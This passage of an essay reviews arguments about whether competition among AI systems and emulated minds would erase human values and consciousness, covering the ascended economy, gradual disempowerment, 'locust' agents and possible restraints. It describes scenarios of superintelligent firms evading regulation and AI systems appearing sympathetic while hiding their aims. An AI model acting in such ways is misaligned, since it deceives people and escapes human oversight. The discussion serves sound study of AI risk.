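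He also doubted that the process would end with contented workers, and gave the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a customer wants to drive a child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a program that evolves better designs, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with a superintelligent manager. Each change raises profits. Later, banks run by algorithms supply the money, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated firms. If every company does the same, the economy can keep growing, and even expand into space, without serving anyone. Alexander called this the ascended economy and credited the idea to his possibly mistaken reading of Nick Land.

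This leads to Bostrom's empty society more directly, because nobody has to remove consciousness from robots that never had it. Alexander thought Hanson's ems were partway to the same outcome and expected employers to push them further. A common antidepressant can already suppress sexual desire, and stimulants can hold attention on a task. Because an em has no body to harm and can be restored from a backup, an employer could apply far stronger versions of these effects to chosen parts of its brain. Alexander worried most about employers directly controlling a worker's reward centre, because such a worker might never want to think about anything except the job.

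He saw "almost no interesting difference" between a world of such workers and one without people, and wasn't sure what it would mean for them to be conscious. But this conflates two losses that Bostrom had distinguished, since a worker who thinks only about the job may still feel pleasure or misery.

Many readers doubted that an economy could lose its connection to people, and Alexander responded in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagined a steel company that accepts mining robots as payment and a robot company that accepts steel. The two could trade with each other forever and fill the universe with steel and robots. But he could not see why anyone would pay to start such a loop. The first companies must sell to humans, the next must sell to those companies, and so on, and every chain of ownership should end with human shareholders. He concluded that a loop could form only by accident, and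 gave the example of two pricing programs that had driven the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million by reacting to each other. That loop changed only a price, while a loop of real factories would also need land, ore and energy, which somebody already owns.

Alexander described a second accident, in which a hundred layers of companies each serve the layer below slightly wrongly. If every layer kept 99% of the original purpose, about 37% would survive after a hundred layers, and less than 1% would survive if every layer kept 95%. Real errors need not compound like this, because buyers complain and switch suppliers, but only if they notice the error. Even an economy that kept its original purpose might become absurd once it had far outgrown its few billion human customers. Alexander imagined it fetching them glacier water from Pluto.

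He worried more about control. Companies already look for loopholes in the rules that stop them from polluting or exploiting people, and a superintelligent company would find more of them. Regulating business would then become the same problem as giving a superintelligence the right values, so the difficulty Alexander had hoped a Gardener would solve would return in every large firm. He ended by saying that he did not expect this future, because he thought a superintelligence would probably transform the world before an economy could form around it.

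In the review, Alexander also made a larger retreat from his 2014 position. He wrote that one could call the ascended economy "morally neutral" if its machines felt nothing or were permanently content. Hanson convinced him that humans could survive alongside it, at least for a while, and he imagined them in enclaves like those of the Amish, living comfortably on their investments. He judged this only slightly worse than a future under a friendly superintelligence. In *Meditations on Moloch*, competition would destroy even a small preserve. The enclaves differ because property rights hold there, but Alexander did not say why he had become more confident that they would. If he was right in 2016, *c* is well above zero and a risky Gardener is a much worse bet.

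### Whether good workers need whole minds

Hanson replied to the review in *Alexander on Age of Em* (2016). He noted that Alexander accepted nearly all of the book's claims about what an em economy would be like, and that they disagreed about how likely and how valuable it was, subjects on which he claimed less expertise. But he rejected Alexander's picture of drugged and narrowed workers on economic grounds. He argued that human habits and mental faculties exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expected employers to repair and repurpose them rather than replace them. He said that workers who take breaks get more done, and that a wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities. He added that people who attend only to the task in front of them often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help sustain.

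Breaks are the weakest of these examples, because copying offers a way around them. In a passage of the book quoted in *Book Review*, Hanson estimated that performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of mental work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest, so rest should fill roughly a tenth of the working day. But an employer could save a surgeon's mind after a good night's sleep, run it until it tires, delete it and start the saved version again. Hanson expected many tasks to last about an hour. Alexander described a further trick in which one em goes on holiday every day, while a thousand copies of it, made each morning, work until the employer deletes them. Each copy remembers a life full of holidays, although 99.9% of the ems are at work at any moment. Workers would still need rest mainly in jobs that require them to remember what happened the day before.

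Hanson's point about social skill has a different weakness, which is that office politics helps the person who is good at it but may not help the firm. An employer who can staff a whole department with copies of one trusted em might prefer workers who don't bother with it. The case for mind wandering is stronger, because a worker who thinks only about the task cannot notice that it is the wrong task. That is a reason to keep curiosity in researchers and managers, but perhaps not in an em that checks invoices.

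A reader replied under Hanson's post that a company would need to improve only one em. If a modified em did the same work with 10% less computing power, its copies could take over an industry, and the researchers could earn a fortune from licences. That potential profit would make even expensive experiments on minds worthwhile, but it doesn't show which changes would succeed. Alexander left the same question open. Stimulants are evidence that a drug can narrow attention, but not that a permanently narrowed mind does better work over a whole career.

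Hanson used Alexander himself as an example when arguing about value. Alexander worked full time as a psychiatrist and still wrote long, careful essays, so an em economy would want many copies of him much as he was. Hanson found it odd that such a person should see worth only in leisure, when most of the people we admire are workaholics. This is a good defence of people who love their work, but Alexander had not attacked them. He was worried about workers whose employers had removed their ability to care about anything but work, and Hanson did not say whether those lives would be worth living too. Alexander also did not say how much of a mind an employer could remove before its life stopped mattering.

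Hanson added that he was not offering "any long term assurances" and that it was reasonable to worry about what we would lose. He claimed only that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive in the early em era. Repairing an inherited faculty makes sense while nobody knows how to build a better one, but the case for it weakens as engineers learn more. According to Alexander's account of the book, the whole em era lasts millennia for fast ems but only a year or two on an ordinary calendar.

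## Later arguments on whether competition destroys value, 2017 to 2026

Hanson's defense of whole minds covers only the early em era, which leaves the long run open. Competition could eliminate consciousness only if unconscious minds did the same work more cheaply and had enough time to replace conscious ones. Writers after 2016 questioned both conditions. They also asked whether agents with good values could win the competition without permanently giving anything up.

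### Whether consciousness is a cost

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that if consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, anything smart enough to outcompete people will be at least as conscious as they are. He thought successful machines may well lack consciousness if only a few useful kinds of processing produce it. He noted that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, which existing AI systems lack and may not need. This is weak evidence that machines will lack consciousness, because the waves could be a side effect of how neurons work together. He was more cautious here than in July 2014, when he treated the loss of everything unproductive as a necessary result of competition.

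Bradshaw (2019) posted *How worried should I be about a childless Disneyland?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. He thought a civilisation of machines was at high risk of lacking consciousness unless people took steps to prevent this. In a reply, Max Carpendale guessed that most designs for an intelligent system would be conscious, apart from something like a giant lookup table, but said he had nothing substantial to support this intuition.

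Bradshaw also worried that nobody would notice the loss. He quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expected developers to be able to make AI systems extremely sympathetic regardless of what the systems really wanted. Buyers who care about consciousness might then pay for a convincing imitation of it. Even Bostrom's auditor of minds could help only if it knew which features to look for.

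A gradual loss would be harder to stop than a sudden one. If a single known change removed consciousness, people could ban it. Bostrom's outsourcers instead give up one faculty at a time, and each step looks like a sensible trade.

Selection also takes time. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. The historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and more often ill than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer.

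Assadi argues that technology now changes too quickly for the most competitive practices to spread everywhere before conditions change again. Many countries can therefore keep rules that cost them money, such as tight limits on nuclear power. If technology slows down, those practices may have time to spread. Alexander assumed such a slowdown in his 2014 essay, where agents had reached the physical limits of technology. But fast change protects humans better than ems, which could copy themselves daily and so go through far more generations of selection in the same time.

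### Competing first and spending later

Christiano replied to Bradshaw that, in the long run, whether the AI systems of the next century are conscious matters little compared with which futures they try to bring about. He argued that machines with good aims would work out what is valuable and create it even if they were not conscious themselves. Conscious machines with bad aims would have no reason to create happy successors. Another participant objected that developers might only partly succeed in giving machines good aims, and that if they built in a fixed goal, a mistake about consciousness could become permanent. Christiano agreed that some plans would require settling our values before anyone builds the machines.

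His answer assumes that machines with good aims will still have power when the time comes to use it. People were already making an argument for this when Alexander wrote about Bostrom's Disneyland. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people can first gather resources as greedily as one that wants paperclips, then use them to create happy people once the competition is over. Competition would then favour patience, because the agents that care most about the distant future would save the most resources.

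The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this idea in a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025). He used Christiano's name for it, the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever their rivals do.

Suppose that a holding grows by 5% per period if its owner reinvests everything, and by 4% if the owner spends the difference on music and leisure. Relative to a rival that reinvests everything, the spender's holding after 100 periods is:

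(1.04 ÷ 1.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.38

After 100 periods the spender has fallen to 38% of its original size relative to the rival, and after 1,000 periods it is below 0.01%. A patient owner, who spends nothing until the end, keeps pace with the rival and after 100 periods has more than 130 times its original holding to spend. By then the spender has used up about 12 times its original holding and has about 50 times left, so it has also become much richer, even though its share has fallen.

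Waiting could be a very small disadvantage in space, where a probe would need to carry only instructions for what to build after the race. If those instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years.

However, an owner who waits may lose the property, or may stop wanting what it was saving for. At 5% growth per period, an owner who cares only about the expected total should stop waiting if the chance of losing everything exceeds about 4.8% per period. A 3% chance of theft alone is acceptable, but adding a separate 3% chance that the owner's values change makes waiting a losing bet, because 1.05 × 0.97 × 0.97 is slightly less than 1. Machines might keep the risk of changing values low. Assadi points out that they need not age or die, and that it may be possible to reset a machine whose goals have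 drifted.

Some values also can't be postponed. Sick people need treatment now, and someone who objects to miserable workers may not accept a thousand years of misery in return for a happy ending. An employer with excellent long-term aims might even remove consciousness from its workers during the race and plan to restore it later. Patient competitors could thus keep their good aims through a period as empty as the one Bostrom feared, but they would achieve those aims only if the race ended.

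### Rivals that want only to grow

Carlsmith distinguished between labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values favour. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the parents supply the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children are what the parents value. He was confident that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive at almost everything. Human values could still compete if capable machines worked to promote them, and the things people care about need not do any work. This weakens the Disneyland argument's step from unconscious workers to a world without consciousness. Unconscious machines could earn the money that supports conscious people, as long as those people, or agents who care about them, still control the money.

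He then distinguished two ways in which competition can harm good values, and thought that *Meditations on Moloch* had not separated them enough. Some contests, such as arms races, leave every side worse off, so all sides would gain from a treaty. Better technology may make such treaties easier, and Carlsmith was hopeful about these cases. In other contests, a rival likes the contest itself, and a treaty doesn't help. He called such rivals "locusts", meaning agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maker would agree to stop such waste, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, but a locust has nothing to gain from stopping.

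Good agents may also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie or steal, have to protect fragile human bodies, or stop to think while less careful rivals press ahead. Carlsmith admitted that his argument was slightly unfair, because he could choose the most dangerous rival from all possible value systems, and real competition might never produce it. But he also saw a steady pressure toward such rivals, since an agent that starts to want power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that wants it only as a means.

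How much a locust gains depends on how long growth continues. If its holdings grow by 5.05% per period while a patient agent's grow by 5%, the patient agent still has 95% of its original size relative to the locust after 100 periods and 62% after 1,000. By then the patient agent's holdings have multiplied by about 10²¹, and nothing can grow at that rate for much longer in a finite universe. A small advantage in growth therefore may not have time to become overwhelming. Once growth ends, the outcome depends on whether owners can keep what they have, because a locust that can seize territory can keep gaining after every star has been claimed.

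One commenter under the talk guessed that there is about an 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space, because the distances are so great that whoever reaches a star system first could hold it by using a small part of its resources for defence. The commenter concluded that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The same commenter guessed that there is about a 40% chance that agents could trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a different state that would destroy everything it reached and that no local defence could stop.

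Carlsmith also questioned whether a world of locusts would lack conscious experience. Locusts must build spaceships and outwit one another, so they probably need to be intelligent. If every sophisticated mind that models itself is conscious, their world would contain a lot of experience. He was less hopeful about pleasure. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, but its usefulness gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak. He suggested that such a world might resemble nature today, which some people admire and others find horrifying. It would fail differently from Bostrom's Disneyland, and perhaps worse, because its inhabitants could suffer.

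### Institutions that no longer need people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over society without copied minds, locusts, or any machine seizing power. In its scenario, firms replace human workers and then human managers. AI systems produce more and more of the culture that shapes what people want. Governments come to rely on AI to run an efficient bureaucracy in which citizens have little say. Each change makes the others easier, since economic power shapes politics and culture, and both of these affect the economy in turn.

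A government that depends on workers to pay taxes and serve as soldiers has reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If automated firms supply the revenue and machines supply the defence, that reason weakens. It doesn't vanish, because officials may care about citizens and may still have to obey the law. But a state that spends less on its people could have more to spend on competing with other states. The result resembles Alexander's ascended economy, except that culture and government change along with the companies.

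Property protects people, as it did in the human enclaves Alexander imagined in 2016, only as well as courts and governments enforce it, and these are among the institutions that might stop needing people. Carlsmith thought this kind of worry was clearest when put in terms of competition. Even if engineers learned to make AI systems do exactly what their owners want, owners who looked after people might still lose to owners who did not.

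Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit et al. portray society sliding towards catastrophe with almost no opposition. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a change. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it. Jedlička argues that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off a sudden social upheaval, a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers' fear of a collapse can cause one even if the bank was sound.

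The objection is convincing against the smooth, inevitable decline that such forecasts can seem to predict, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. A strike works by reducing an employer's output, so it loses its force if machines can do the work. People therefore have the most influence while institutions still depend on them, but a slow decline may not alarm them until after that. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political systems. That could make resistance harder, since a country that slowed down would face competition from one that did not, the problem that led Bostrom to want a singleton.

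### What could restrain competition

Assadi names three conditions, any one of which could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban profitable but unwanted practices. A group of states could agree to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. These conditions offer more options than Alexander's Gardener, since the last requires no central power.

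If competition wins whenever all three conditions are missing, its chance of winning is at least:

chance of no world government × chance of no strong agreement × chance of no strong defence

Each chance assumes that the conditions before it have failed. If each is 50%, the result is 12.5%. To bring it below 1%, a person would have to be nearly 80% confident that each condition would hold. Assadi doesn't defend any particular number and leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad. The formula may also overstate the danger. Under the argument about patience, patient agents with ordinary human values could win an unrestrained race, and the result might be one that many people would have chosen.

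Carlsmith considered more specific restraints. A society might forbid anyone to create locust-like minds, or limit reproduction, weapons, technological progress and the settlement of space. He found these measures frightening, and compared them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. A power strong enough to enforce them might become totalitarian, or stagnate like an old guild that keeps out better craftsmen. It would also need great foresight, because selection can act on firms and ideas as well as on minds.

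One member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every kind of value except the locusts'. That would limit freedom much less, but the authorities might still have to inspect every powerful mind and would have to decide how much ambition is too much. Another member pointed out that a civilisation that restrained itself might later meet aliens that had not. Carlsmith accepted that the restrained civilisation would probably lose, though he suspected that life is so rare that no such aliens are within reach. He still concluded that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint, at least on locust-like values.

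### Which successors Alexander would accept

In 2014 Alexander hoped that new conscious beings might arise by accident in a dead economy. Later, in *Should The Future Be Human?*, he asked what AI systems would have to be like for him to accept them as humanity's successors. He wanted them to be conscious, to be separate individuals and to care about things like art and philosophy. He thought any goal would lead a machine to study physics, because physics is useful, but that music and other arts might come largely from human signalling or from accidents of how our brains work. Ruthlessly optimising machines for one goal could therefore eliminate the arts.

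Alexander did not expect people to avoid the problem by merging with AI. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a human grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expected any similar period for minds in general to be over before anyone had the technology to merge.

Alexander was uneasy about even ideal successors. He imagined a fleet of conscious, cultured aliens coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, and thought that people would be right to fight back. He based this on rights to life, liberty and property, and was most willing to accept replacement by machines that did not use force. A universe full of happy minds would pass Bostrom's test, since somebody would be there to benefit, but Alexander could still object to how those minds had come to own it.

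He expected an outcome somewhere between a galaxy of artistic robots and a cloud of machines making paperclips, and he did not think acceptable successors would appear by default. Making them would take the same work as making machines that people could trust to decide humanity's fate. Christiano's answer to Bradshaw also relies on that work, because unconscious machines can be trusted to bring consciousness back only if someone has given them a reason to want it.
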